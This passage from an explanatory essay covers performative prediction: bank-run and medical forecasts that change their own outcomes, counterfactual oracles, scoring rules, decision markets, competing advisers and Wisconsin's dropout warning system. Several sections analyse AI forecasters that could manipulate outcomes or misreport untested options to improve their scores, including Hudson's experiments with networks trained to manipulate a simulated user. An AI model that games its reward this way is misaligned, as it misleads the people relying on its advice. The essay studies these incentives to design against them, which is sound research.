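The first term measures how far the forecast is from the true chance. The second measures how much the forecast gains or loses by changing that chance. In supervised learning, the program records the forecast, waits for the outcome and adjusts the forecast towards it. By then the outcome is a fixed 0 or 1, so the adjustment contains the first term but not the second. At 90% the first term is zero, so on average training stops there. The second term is about −0.51 at that point, so a method that included it would keep raising the forecast until it reached 100%.

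Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, training without the second term settles on self-consistent forecasts, which are the performatively stable ones from the intensive-care example. Prediction markets tend to behave similarly when each trader is too small to move the price much. No trader then gains by distorting the price, so it ends up close to a self-consistent forecast.

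The answer that training reaches depends on the first forecast. In the bank example, any first forecast below 60% leads to 10%, and any above 60% leads to 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues consider such a system safer than one that chooses its answer to suit a goal, and for a powerful oracle they are probably right. But if the newspaper's records come mostly from a financial crisis and its first forecast is 65%, honest training will bring the chance of a run to 90%, even though nobody intended it.

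A developer can also bring the second term back accidentally. Policy-gradient methods, which are common in reinforcement learning, try different forecasts and make the ones that scored well more likely. Because the score already reflects the forecast's effect on the outcome, these methods move towards the best-scoring forecast instead of an honest one. Hudson's examples, searching for the forecast with the best expected score and choosing among models by their results, have the same effect.

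Rubi and Johannes raise a different doubt about supervised training. If an oracle learns only from historical records, its training data contains no examples of its own forecasts affecting anything. A model that would ignore its influence and a model that would exploit it could fit those records equally well, so the developer can't tell from the training loss which one has emerged. Rubi and Johannes call an oracle that ignores its influence "consequence-blind". They think such an oracle would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default, and they don't know how to train for it. They are somewhat more hopeful that an oracle will consider each prediction separately, without sacrificing one to make later ones easier.

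So many ordinary training methods do never reward manipulation, but that doesn't establish what the finished system will do. The evidence on the other side is also limited. Oesterheld and colleagues calculated which forecasts would score best, but they didn't train a forecaster to see whether it would learn to start bank runs.

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe a current attempt to build such a predictor at LawZero, a research organisation led by Yoshua Bengio. They argue that agency requires intelligence, goals and the means to act, and that developers can pursue intelligence while limiting the other two. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training the predictor so that the consequences of its forecasts never feed back into its learning. A separate component would decide what to publish.

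### Forecasting as if nobody will read the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke take a more direct approach with their counterfactual oracle. Each time someone asks it a question, the system has a small chance of hiding the answer from everyone. If this "erasure" (E) happens, an automatic process waits for the outcome and gives the oracle a reward S, computed with a proper scoring rule. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads the answer.

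What readers do therefore can't affect the oracle's reward, which is zero whenever anyone reads its answer. Its best strategy is to report the probability of the event given E, meaning the probability if nobody learns the answer. That probability doesn't depend on the report, so an ordinary proper scoring rule works again.

To illustrate the design, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. If people did see it, a company earned 70% of what it would have earned otherwise plus 60% of the prediction. The network's error fell to zero when the predictions stayed hidden, but not when people read them. For a company that would have earned 6, the trained network predicts 6, and publishing that prediction raises the profit to 7.8. The self-consistent prediction is 10.5.

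Suppose a bank run has a 20% chance if the newspaper prints nothing. The counterfactual oracle announces 20%, which lowers the true chance to 15.8%. The forecast is then about four points too high, but the oracle didn't introduce the error to improve its score. Medical hold-out sets work in much the same way and have the same drawback, because the system can learn only from cases in which people went without the forecast.

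When a forecast is a warning, users may want it not to come true. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that when people ask an oracle about future risks, its answers ought to be self-negating. It proposes a version in which answers are erased only in the oracle's model of the world, so users never have to go without one. The forecast then depends on how well that model represents a situation the designers no longer create.

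Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the approach answers the wrong question. People who consult an oracle know they will read its answer, so "assuming I never learn this" is already false when they ask. This is a serious problem for a depositor who wants to know whether the bank will survive now that the forecast is public, but less so for a doctor who wants to know what will happen without treatment.

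The separation from readers is also fragile. If the system hides an answer and its users ask a second oracle the same question, the outcome depends on the second answer. The first oracle may anticipate this and take the second answer into account in its forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that users must not ask again, but Rubi and Johannes expect people who badly want to know to ask again, perhaps in different words.

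Several oracles can also undo each other's precautions. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each build a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle ignores the effect of its own forecast but accounts for the other's, which will still be public. Suppose two newspapers do this for the bank, and depositors react the same way to either forecast. If one announces p, the other announces f(p), the first responds to that, and so on. The forecasts end up at 10% or 90%, just as they would with a single oracle that learned from its published forecasts. Each oracle could avoid this loop by forecasting what would happen in a world without any oracles. But such a world may be too different from ours for the forecasts to be useful, and nobody can collect training data from it.

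Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can give only answers from a short list that people have checked for danger, such as yes or no. This could stop a clever oracle from writing a persuasive message, but it wouldn't protect the bank, since "yes, there will be a run" may be enough to cause one. They acknowledge that the design is worst for questions where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely.

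### Fining a forecaster who exaggerates

Human experts face scrutiny as well as scoring. A regulator who suspects that a bank analyst has exaggerated a risk can demand the analyst's working papers. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds this possibility to the model. An expert who is caught pays a fine, and the probability of being caught grows with the gap between the forecast and p, the event's true probability before the forecast.

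In one version, which Chan calls drift, the event's probability moves part of the way towards the forecast. Suppose the starting probability, p, is 70% and it moves 30% of the way. With Brier loss and no fine, the best-scoring forecast is 85%. If the expected fine equals the squared gap between the forecast and p, the best forecast is about 74%. If the fine is ten times as large, the best forecast is 70.6%. However large the fine, the best forecast never falls all the way to 70%, because very small exaggerations attract almost no fine but still make the outcome more predictable. Chan proves that this holds for every strictly proper scoring rule unless p is 0%, 50% or 100%.

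Chan proposes to stop rewarding accuracy. If the expert earns a fixed salary, the forecast affects only the expected fine, and reporting p minimizes it. Chan admits that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm. Developers could add a penalty to its training loss, but they would need to know p to calculate the penalty, and p is what they wanted the algorithm to estimate.

In the model, p also counts as the honest answer even if announcing it makes it false. Chan's other version, reversion, describes an election in which an extreme forecast makes voters complacent and the result closer. If a candidate starts with a 90% chance and the expert says so, the chance falls to about 64%. The expert still passes the audit, although the forecast is now wrong by about 26 points. An audit that checked for self-consistency instead wouldn't help the bank's depositors, because forecasts of 10% and 90% would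 both pass.

### Reporting a range by a rule set in advance

Heitzig accepts that forecasts influence people, since people consult an oracle to learn something and act on it. Heitzig's concern is that the oracle can choose among several self-consistent answers. To remove that choice, Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a range of probabilities determined by a fixed rule.

The rule has to anticipate how people use a range. Someone who hears "10% to 50%" may act on the whole range, on its upper half or on a single value in it. Write f(C′) for the probability of the event when people act on some part C′ of the reported set C. Heitzig calls the set strongly self-consistent if

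C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

Whatever part of the answer set people rely on, the resulting probability is also in the set, and every probability in the set could result from relying on some part of it. The empty part stands for giving no answer, so the set always includes the baseline, which is the probability without a forecast. Many sets may satisfy the equation, and the oracle must report the smallest. The Knaster-Tarski theorem on ordered sets guarantees that a smallest one exists. If the forecast has no effect, the set contains only the baseline.

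These sets can have gaps, so for practical use Heitzig suggests requiring an interval. If higher forecasts never make the event less likely, and the reaction to a range always falls within the span of reactions to its individual values, the interval runs from the baseline to the self-consistent forecast that people would reach by starting at the baseline and repeatedly asking the oracle to correct its forecast. If the bank's baseline is 20%, the corrected forecasts are 15.8%, 12.9% and so on towards 10%, and the newspaper reports "10% to 20%".

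This answer is true, fairly precise and calming, but it depends heavily on the baseline. At 59% the newspaper would report "10% to 59%", and at 61% it would report "61% to 90%". A two-point difference in the estimate therefore changes the message from probable safety to probable collapse. A newspaper that always publishes a forecast also has no recent evidence about what happens when it doesn't. Heitzig leaves open how to estimate reactions to reports that nobody has made, since the oracle only observes what happens after the reports it does make.

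Heitzig also gives an example in which the range itself unsettles people. A founder asks an oracle whether her startup will succeed, and announcing 10%, 80% or 90% would make that her actual chance. Without a forecast her chance is 40%, and the wider the range the oracle gives, the closer her chance stays to that baseline. The smallest self-consistent set runs from 10% to about 26%, followed by scattered single values up to 40%, and leaves out both optimistic answers. A more even-handed version of the rule includes every self-consistent forecast. It gives "10% to 90%", which is correct but tells the founder very little, and her chance after hearing it is about 41%.

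Even if the oracle has no discretion, its designers still have to choose between the smallest set and the even-handed one. Bengio and colleagues would let the component that publishes the forecast choose among self-consistent answers, using written criteria that outsiders can audit. They suggest, for example, preferring the answer with the lowest predicted probability of harm. For the bank, that would be 10%, even if the baseline is 61%, whereas Heitzig's rule would print "61% to 90%". Both reports would be accurate, but printing 10% leaves the bank with a 90% chance of avoiding a run. The designers would have to say openly which outcome counts as harm. This is easy for a bank run but much harder for a share price, because buyers and sellers want opposite things.

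## An adviser that compares two treatments and is scored on only one

The newspaper in the bank-run example had several correct forecasts to choose from because each one changed what depositors did. A doctor choosing between two drugs can avoid that problem by asking for a separate forecast for each. Suppose drug A cures 50% of patients like this one and drug B cures 25%. Both figures are true whatever the doctor hears or prescribes. But each patient takes only one drug, so nobody can check the forecast for the other, and an adviser that maximises its score can exploit this.

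### When a separate forecast for each action stays correct

Boeken and colleagues call an outcome forecast-invariant, given the action, if its probability doesn't depend on what the adviser announces. Write F for the forecast, T for the treatment and Y for the outcome, and let do(F) mean that the adviser announces F. The condition is then

P(Y | T, do(F)) = P(Y | T).

Their theorem concerns a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each factor to whatever it directly affects. If the forecast can affect the outcome only through the treatment, and no hidden factor influences both treatment and outcome, the condition holds and P(Y | T) is the only correct forecast. Boeken and colleagues also prove that if the diagram allows another route between forecast and outcome, some pattern of reactions that fits the diagram has no correct forecast.

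Either requirement can fail in a clinic. Suppose doctors withhold a drug from frail patients only when its forecast is poor. The patients who take it after a poor forecast are then healthier than those who take it after a good one, so its success rate depends on the forecast even though the drug is the same. A good forecast may also encourage a patient and so help them recover, regardless of which drug they take.

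Defining the actions too vaguely also causes problems. Hudson imagines a diner who gets a forecast for each nearby restaurant but not for each dish. The adviser can still influence what the diner orders, for example by predicting that they won't enjoy the meal, so that they pick something cheap.

In Boeken and colleagues' epidemic example, the correct forecast is a 0% chance of a surge with social distancing and a 100% chance without it. Policy makers who want to avoid a surge will always choose distancing, so they see the 0% forecast come true but never find out whether the 100% forecast was right. Boeken and colleagues call a forecast observationally correct if it is right for the actions people might take after hearing it, and counterfactually correct if it is right for the actions they certainly won't take. They also mention a study of Covid in Germany and Poland that took the simpler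 approach of forecasting only a short time ahead, before new health measures could have much effect.

Conditional forecasts can also end the swings that retraining causes. If the intensive-care unit always gave extra care to some patients and not to others, its model could learn both risks of death, 90% without the care and 20% with it, and later rounds would produce the same estimates. Boeken and colleagues prove that one round of retraining is enough if every action always has some chance of happening, there is sufficient data, and the model can represent the true probabilities.

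### A false forecast that nobody tests

Othman and Sandholm (2010), in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, showed how an adviser can profit from the forecast that nobody tests. Boeken and colleagues give a version of their example with Brier loss, and its numbers fit the two drugs. If the adviser reports 50% for A and 25% for B, the doctor prescribes A, and the adviser's expected loss is 0.25. If it claims 20% for A and still reports 25% for B, the doctor prescribes B. The expected loss is then

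0.25 × (1 − 0.25)² + 0.75 × 0.25² ≈ 0.19.

The adviser scores better because a drug that usually fails has more predictable results than one that works half the time. But the doctor now cures 25 of every 100 patients instead of 50. An auditor would find the record perfectly calibrated, since a quarter of the patients recovered after a forecast of 25%. The record includes no patients who took A, so it contains no evidence that the 20% forecast for A was false.

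Othman and Sandholm's original example used the logarithmic rule, under which the same false report lowers the expected loss from 0.69 to 0.56. In the intensive-care example, Hudson finds that the best-scoring adviser would report that the risk of death is 90% without extra care and even higher with it, so that the unit withholds the care.

An adviser may even gain by misreporting the chance that the treatment people choose will work. Suppose a hospital uses a cheap drug whenever its forecast chance of success is at least 15%, and otherwise uses an expensive one that works half the time. The cheap drug really works 10% of the time. An honest adviser has an expected Brier loss of 0.25, because the hospital uses the expensive drug. If the adviser claims 15% for the cheap drug, the hospital uses it and the expected loss falls to 0.05² + 0.09 ≈ 0.09. A calibration check would catch this error,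 even though it improves the adviser's Brier score. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules are open to this kind of manipulation if the designer can't restrict how users respond.

### What the impossibility results rule out

Othman and Sandholm proved that if the user always takes the action that looks best, no symmetric scoring rule gives a single adviser the right incentives. A symmetric rule, such as the Brier or logarithmic rule, treats all outcomes alike, so its designer doesn't have to say which ones are good.

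Othman and Sandholm also showed that the problem arises in markets where experts take turns correcting a shared forecast and earn money for improving it. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager who will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives one developer a 60% chance and the other 80%. An expert who believes the true figures are 70% and 80% can improve only the 60% forecast, and earns money for this only if the manager hires that developer. The expert therefore has a reason to lower the market's forecast for the other developer to below 70%.

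Othman and Sandholm's market result covers only users who always take the action that looks best. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that a market can make honesty the uniquely best strategy only if every action has a positive probability of being taken. To see why, suppose the user never takes some action, and two experts disagree only about that action. The experts would then agree on the expected score of each other's reports. If honesty were strictly best for both, each would have to expect a higher score from their own report than from the other's, which is impossible when they agree on both expected scores.

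These results still leave several ways to get useful advice. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) treats a number of them as interchangeable ways to score an adviser on something its advice can't distort. One is to use a proxy or an outcome that people observe before the decision. A hospital might score its adviser on a test result that arrives before the doctor chooses a drug, although accuracy about the test wouldn't guarantee accuracy about the cure.

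### Choosing partly at random

In Chen and colleagues' solution, the user chooses partly at random and divides each score by the probability of the action taken. If the doctor prescribes a drug with probability d, the adviser is scored on that drug with probability d, and its loss is multiplied by 1/d. The two factors cancel, so the adviser's expected loss is the sum of its expected losses for all the drugs.

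Suppose the doctor gives 90% of patients the drug that looks better and 10% the other. An honest adviser's expected total loss is 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.44, however the doctor divides the patients. Claiming 20% for drug A raises the first term to 0.34 and the total to 0.53. Honesty is now strictly best for both drugs. This guarantee covers the full range of possible outcomes for each action, and the adviser doesn't need to know what the user values.

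Giving B to 10% of patients means that the doctor cures 47.5 in 100 instead of 50, because B is the worse drug. A share of 1% would raise this to 49.75, but the score for each patient who took B would then be multiplied by 100. In a market, the organiser's largest possible payout grows without limit as the smallest probability approaches zero. Chen and colleagues therefore calculate the lowest probability that the organiser can afford for each action, which is the largest payout before scaling divided by the budget. With a payout of $1,000 and a budget of $20,000, this is 5%. If there were ten possible actions, these minimums would add up to 50%, and the user would take the best-looking action only 55% of the time.

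The user also has to keep to the stated probabilities. Suppose the doctor promises to give 10% of patients the drug that looks worse but does so for only 2%, and still scales the scores as if it were 10%. By the same arithmetic, an honest adviser then expects a loss of about 0.31, while one that claims 20% for A expects 0.27, so the adviser again does better by misreporting.

Chen and colleagues admit that such promises are hard to believe, because managers would rather hire the faster developer. Hudson adds that people can't commit to actions that are bad enough, and may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose. Training an AI this way also requires more data as those probabilities shrink. If a doctor prescribes a drug to one patient in a hundred, a thousand patients provide only ten outcomes for that drug.

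### Paying the adviser by results

In *Decision Scoring Rules* (2020), Oesterheld and Conitzer asked what a user can learn without choosing at random. Their simplest scheme gives the adviser a fixed share of whatever the user gains. Suppose an adviser earns $1 per cure and believes that A cures 50% of patients and B cures 25%. It expects 50 cents from A and 25 cents from B, so it recommends A, the better treatment. But it would earn just as much if it said that A cured 99% of patients, or gave any other number that led the user to choose A.

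Oesterheld and Conitzer get an honest number by selling the adviser shares at a rising price. In the simplest version, an adviser that reports a chance p of a cure with the recommended drug receives

py − p²/2,

where y is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. It is as if the adviser bought a quantity p of shares that each pay $1 for a cure, at a price that starts at zero and rises by a cent for every hundredth of a share. The adviser does best to keep buying until the price equals the chance of a cure. For A it buys half a share for 12.5 cents, which pays 25 cents on average and leaves an expected profit of 12.5 cents. For B the expected profit is about 3 cents. The adviser therefore recommends A and reports 50%. This is close to McCarthy's idea of selling the weatherman the business.

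For a yes-or-no outcome, the formula equals half of y minus the Brier loss, so a bonus for each cure is enough to correct the Brier loss in this case. Whoever sets the bonus has to know that a cure is the good outcome, so the scoring rule is no longer symmetric.

With more than two possible outcomes, the adviser's incentives are weaker. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such a scheme can give a strict incentive for honesty only about the best action and its expected utility, not about the chance of a particular side effect. Rewarding accuracy about anything else would favour actions with predictable results. In their example, the best action leads to several equally likely outcomes, and another action leads to a bad outcome for certain. With four equally likely outcomes, an honest forecast for the best action has an expected score of 0.25 under their version of the Brier rule, where higher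 is better. An honest forecast for the bad action scores 1, so the adviser recommends that action.

Hudson's main objection is that the user has to put a value on outcomes. A hospital that rewarded the adviser only for cures would encourage it to recommend a drug that cured slightly more patients but left many with nerve damage. The scheme can also fail if the outcome changes what the user wants or their ability to report it. But the user has to value only the outcome that happens, which may be easier than judging a long list of possibilities in advance.

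Oesterheld and Conitzer show that when a user has several advisers, none of them should be able to profit from the user's failure, as a trader can by betting against a company's shares. In one of their examples, one expert sometimes knows the best action, recommends it and earns a share of the result. Another expert forecasts what will happen if the user follows the recommendation. This forecast can't change the decision, so it can be scored with an ordinary Brier score.

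### Removing the reward for predictable outcomes

Boeken and colleagues show that a single adviser can have a strict incentive to forecast the full range of outcomes if the user knows how much the actions differ in expected utility. The adviser receives the user's utility plus a small bonus for accuracy. If utility and the accuracy score both run from 0 to 1, the user multiplies the accuracy score by a weight, Δ, that is smaller than the difference in expected utility between any two actions, so the bonus can never make up for recommending a worse action.

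The two drugs differ by 0.25, so a weight of 0.2 on the accuracy score is safe. If that score is 1 minus the Brier loss, an honest adviser expects a total of 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65, while an adviser that gets the doctor to prescribe B expects at most 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.81 ≈ 0.41.

The weight on accuracy is much harder to set when two treatments are nearly equal. Suppose a full recovery has a utility of 1 and a partial one 0.5. Treatment C brings a full recovery in 51% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while treatment D always brings a partial recovery. C is better by 0.01 on average. On a three-outcome version of the accuracy score, an honest adviser expects 0.75 for C and 1 for D. If accuracy has a weight of 0.2, the adviser's expected total reward is 0.66 for recommending C and 0.70 for recommending D. A weight below 0.01 makes it recommend C but leaves almost no reward for accuracy.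 Boeken and colleagues suggest that it is reasonable to assume a large difference between the options in choices such as whether to attempt a risky operation.

Their other proposal requires no value judgment. Only the unpredictability term in the Brier loss, q(1 − q), rewards predictable outcomes. A user who could subtract it would be left with the forecast's squared error, which they call the divergence. One patient's result can't reveal it, but results from several similar patients can. If n patients took the same drug after a forecast of p, and a share r of them recovered, the estimate is

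(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

The subtraction corrects for chance variation in the sample, so on average the estimate equals the true squared error. The estimate needs at least two patients per drug. Even with only two, the adviser has the right incentive, although its scores will be noisy.

Under this method, the adviser has no motive to misreport to get the doctor to prescribe B, but it isn't penalized for doing so either. A report of 20% for A and 25% for B has an expected divergence of zero, the same as an honest report, because the doctor still never tests the forecast for A. In the bank-run example, the method would also rate the three self-consistent forecasts as equally good.

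### Setting two advisers against each other

Hudson's solution is to ask two advisers and score each one by how much it beats the other. For the drug that the doctor prescribes, the first adviser earns the second's Brier loss minus its own, and the second earns the opposite, so their scores always sum to zero. If they report p₁ and p₂ and the true chance is q, the first adviser's expected score is

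(p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)².

The unpredictability term q(1 − q) appears in both losses and cancels out.

When the advisers disagree about a drug, the doctor believes the more favourable forecast, then prescribes the drug that looks best. Hudson calls this rule "optimistic" in an early version of the paper. Suppose both advisers claim 20% for A and report 25% for B. The doctor prescribes B and both score zero. Either adviser can do better by honestly reporting 50% for A. The doctor then believes the higher figure and prescribes A, and the honest adviser beats its rival by 0.3² = 0.09.

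Overstating B doesn't work either. If both advisers forecast that B cures 60% of patients, the doctor prescribes it. One adviser can then correct its forecast to 25% and outscore the other by 0.35² ≈ 0.12. The doctor still prescribes B because the other adviser still forecasts 60%. Hudson proves more generally that in any equilibrium, where neither adviser can gain by changing only its own report, the user takes the best action and both advisers forecast its outcome honestly.

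Honest forecasts for the other actions are among the best strategies, but some false forecasts do equally well. Competition still limits how false they can be. Under the logarithmic rule, for example, an adviser that says B never works risks an unlimited loss, because its rival could claim that B works 51% of the time, get the doctor to prescribe it and win by a large margin when a patient recovers. Users who want strictly honest forecasts for more actions can choose at random. Unlike in Chen and colleagues' scheme, they can limit the choice to actions they would be willing to take.

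Hudson also proves that every symmetric scoring rule with these properties must be zero-sum in this way, and infers that the right incentives are unlikely to arise by accident. The method can handle many actions. A user can split them in half, ask for forecasts of what will happen if they choose from each half, keep the better half and repeat, which takes ten comparisons for 1,024 actions.

Hudson tested the idea by training neural networks in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, where a simulated user chose better-looking actions more often. The training deliberately let the networks learn from their influence on the user's choice. Without competition, they became very accurate about whichever action the user took, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's utility stopped improving. With competition, accuracy and utility both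 kept rising, whether a network competed against an exact copy of itself or random changes to the network produced two slightly different forecasts.

In another experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate the user. Competition against an exact copy worked about as well as ordinary training that ignores the network's influence on the user. Competition between slightly different forecasts removed the manipulation faster and more completely. The results held when Hudson changed the scoring rule or the way the user combined forecasts. They show that competition can counter an incentive the experimenter built in, but not how often real advisers have one.

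The proof assumes that both advisers know the true probabilities. Suppose one knows that B cures 25% of patients, while the other honestly believes the figure is 60%. The doctor believes the higher figure and prescribes B. The better-informed adviser gains 0.12 per patient from its rival's mistake and has no reason to prevent it.

Averaging the forecasts would help if both advisers were honest, since the averages would be 42.5% for B and 50% for A. Hudson proves that averaging works for two advisers with the same knowledge and a user who maximises expected utility. But here the better-informed adviser could claim that A cures only 34%, which would lower A's average to 42%. The doctor would then prescribe B, and again nobody would test the false forecast. Hudson is less concerned about this when both forecasts come from the same model, and the experiment with slightly different forecasts supports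 that view.

### Choosing which outcomes to forecast

Even honest forecasts can mislead a user if they combine outcomes that the user needs to tell apart. In *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026) give the example of a company deciding whether to replace its software. Either version may exceed its target, meet it, have a minor failure or have a major one, with utilities of 10, 9, 5 and 0. In the same order, the probabilities are 5%, 65%, 25% and 5% for the old software, and 45%, 30%, 5% and 20% for the new. If the forecast gives only a combined probability for two outcomes, the company treats the two as equally likely.

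| Outcomes in the forecast | Expected utility of old software | Expected utility of new software |
|---|---|---|
| All four separately | 7.60 | 7.45 |
| Both successes combined | 7.90 | 7.38 |
| Both successes combined, both failures combined | 7.40 | 7.75 |

Combining the successes doesn't change the decision. Combining the failures as well hides the new version's high risk of a major failure, and the company replaces the software when it shouldn't.

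Hudson and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can reliably get a single adviser to reveal which distinctions matter. Sometimes no distinction matters, so the rule has to give its best score to a report that combines all the outcomes, and the adviser can then submit that report every time. With two advisers, one proposes how to group the outcomes and the other may split the groups further. Both earn more for using fewer groups, but if a split changes the user's decision, the adviser who made it wins a large bonus at the other's expense. The proposer therefore does best to combine only outcomes whose differences don't affect the decision. In one application, language models used this method to choose a small set of software tests that let a weaker model judge which of two programs was better.

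### What honest advice still depends on

Most of these schemes assume that the adviser cares only about its score. An adviser from the company that makes drug B would have another reason to understate A. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules for experts who have a stake in the decision. A payment can offset such a stake only if the user has some idea of its size.

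The adviser must also be able to predict how the user will respond. Competition between two advisers works only if the doctor believes the more favourable forecast, even when the less favourable one seems more plausible. Hudson acknowledges that users may be unwilling to ignore half of what they hear. If the doctor makes exceptions, an adviser may again be able to raise its score by misreporting, as it could when the doctor gave the drug that looked worse to fewer patients than promised.

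Even with perfect incentives, an adviser can report only what it believes. Suppose it believes that A cures 20% of patients, perhaps because doctors used to reserve A for the sickest patients. It reports 20% for A and 25% for B, and the doctor prescribes B to everyone. The forecasts and the patients' results are the same as when the adviser misreported on purpose. Paying the adviser by results doesn't help, because it expects to earn more from B, and competition between two advisers doesn't help if both learned from the same records. Ordinary records of A wouldn't show whether the belief is right either, unless they included how sick the patients were, as with the New Zealand model that predicted a lower risk for people who weren't taking blood-pressure medication.

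Random choice is the only one of these remedies that would reliably expose the mistake. If the doctor saw 200 such patients a year and gave A to 20 of them chosen at random, the adviser would predict 4 recoveries, but there would be about 10. If the 20% forecast were right, 10 or more recoveries would occur in fewer than one in 300 such tests. By the adviser's figures, giving those 20 patients A instead of B would mean one fewer recovery. If the doctor then switched to A for all such patients, about 50 more would recover each year.

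## Dropout warnings in Wisconsin schools

Schools in Wisconsin used a risk score for more than ten years without any of the safeguards in the drug example. Starting in 2012, the state's education department predicted whether each student in grades 6 to 9 would finish high school within four years. It made one prediction per student and did not estimate how much tutoring or counselling would change the student's chances. An accurate prediction can cause harm, as the radiotherapy model's did, but it can also make little difference.

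The Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) used more than 40 pieces of information, including a student's attendance, test scores, suspensions, race and family income, as well as statistics about the school. Twice a year, staff could log on to a state website and see a score from 0 to 100 for each student, with a label of low, moderate or high risk. A student was labelled high risk if the score plus its margin of error was below 78.5, and low risk if the score minus the margin was above 78.5. The margin was about 3 points for nearly everyone, so the high-risk label usually applied to scores below about 75.5. About 11% of students were labelled high risk and 6% moderate risk. High-school counsellors used the labels mainly to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first. The department recommended starting with the high-risk group but didn't require it.

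### Good rankings and misleading scores

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the forecasts for about 215,000 eighth-graders with whether they graduated on time. Nearly 97% of students rated low-risk did, compared with 83% of those rated moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those rated high-risk. The AUC, which measures how well the scores ranked students, was 0.80.

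The scores were much less accurate as probabilities. *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, a Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction guide for schools, says that a student with a score of 60 closely resembles earlier students, 60% of whom graduated on time. But students consistently graduated more often than their scores implied. Perdomo and colleagues call this miscalibration benign, because schools mostly needed to know which students were at greater risk, and students with higher scores did graduate more often.

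That defence works for students as a whole but not for comparisons between groups. White students with a score of about 35 and non-White students with a score of about 60 both graduated roughly 80% of the time. All of them were in the high-risk group, but a school that started with the lowest scores would have reached the White students first. The Markup published its findings in April 2023 in *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*. That October, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction paused the system. In its letter to school districts, the department did not mention the investigation and said it wanted to explore tools that met schools' current needs.

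Where scores were too low, most of the error probably came from the model. Help for students with low scores could also have raised their graduation rate above the forecast, but for White students with a score of 35, it would have had to raise the rate by about 45 percentage points. The evaluation found no effect close to that size.

### Comparing students on either side of a cut-off

Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the labels helped by using a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off. Comparing all high-risk students with everyone else would not have isolated the label's effect, because the two groups differed in many other ways. A student with a score of 75.4 is almost the same as one with 75.6, but only the first gets the high-risk label. If the label leads to useful help, students just below the cut-off should graduate at a higher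 rate than those just above it.

The researchers fitted a straight line to the graduation rates on each side of the cut-off and measured the gap between the lines at the cut-off. The comparison looks fair, because scores did not bunch on one side and students on both sides had similar attendance and backgrounds. The analysis included only districts that logged on to the system at least once a year.

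| Change in label | Distance from cut-off | Students | Effect on graduation (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate | Up to 1 point | 2,746 | +2.2 | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high | Up to 1 point | 1,888 | +4.8 | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| Moderate to high | Up to 0.5 points | 952 | +5.7 | −4.0 to +15.5 |
| Moderate to high | Up to 2 points | 3,461 | +2.4 | −2.5 to +7.3 |

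The main estimate is that the high-risk label raised a student's chance of graduating by 4.8 percentage points. The interval runs from a decrease of 2 points to an increase of about 12, so larger effects in either direction are unlikely, but the label may have had no effect. Wisconsin has about 65,000 students in each grade, of whom roughly 7,150 would get the high-risk label. If the effect at the cut-off applied to all of them, the main estimate would mean about 340 more graduates a year, and the ends of the interval would mean about 140 fewer or 830 more.

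Including students up to two points from the cut-off halves the estimate, to 2.4 points, although Perdomo and colleagues describe the result as largely insensitive to how close students had to be. They also report a 75% confidence interval that excludes zero, but such intervals miss the true effect one time in four.

The data were so noisy that the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was close to 10 points. Detecting a 4.8-point effect as reliably would have taken about four times as many students near the cut-off. The evaluation therefore can't show that the labels worked, but it isn't good evidence that they failed.

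In a second test, Perdomo and colleagues looked for effects anywhere in the range of scores. They trained one model to predict graduation from students' characteristics and another from the same characteristics plus the DEWS score and label. If the forecasts had changed what happened to students, the second model should have done better. The AUCs were 0.862 without the DEWS data and 0.863 with it. But this test works only if similar students got different forecasts more or less by chance, and those differences came mainly from retraining the DEWS model each year. Perdomo and colleagues acknowledge that retraining may not have produced enough variation.

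### How much the school already reveals

Even if the help worked, schools may not have needed individual scores to decide who should get it. Perdomo and colleagues trained two new models on about 160,000 students and tested them on another 40,000. One model used all the available data, while the other used only information about the student's school and district, such as average test scores, spending per student and local incomes, so it couldn't distinguish between classmates.

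Of the 11% of students with the worst forecasts from the full model, 61% graduated on time. The figure for the school-based model was 68%. Adding all the individual information reduced the squared error by only about 10%. Attendance, the most useful single item, reduced it by 4%. The individual information helped so little because Wisconsin's school districts are heavily segregated by income and race. In most schools, even the full model gave nearly all students about the same chance of graduating.

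Perdomo and colleagues argue that the difference between 61% and 68% doesn't matter for choosing whom to help. Suppose tutoring adds 5 points to a student's chance of graduating. Students on both lists have room to gain all 5 points, unlike a student with a 97% chance, who can gain only 3. Tutoring 1,000 students from either list would therefore produce 50 more graduates.

This conclusion assumes that both groups benefit equally. Without help, 390 of every 1,000 students on the full model's list would not graduate on time, compared with 320 on the school-based list. If tutoring instead enabled one in eight of those students to graduate on time, it would produce about 49 more graduates from the first list and 40 from the second. But students on the school-based list had better attendance and test scores, and Perdomo and colleagues suggest that they might respond better to tutoring because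 they were closer to graduating.

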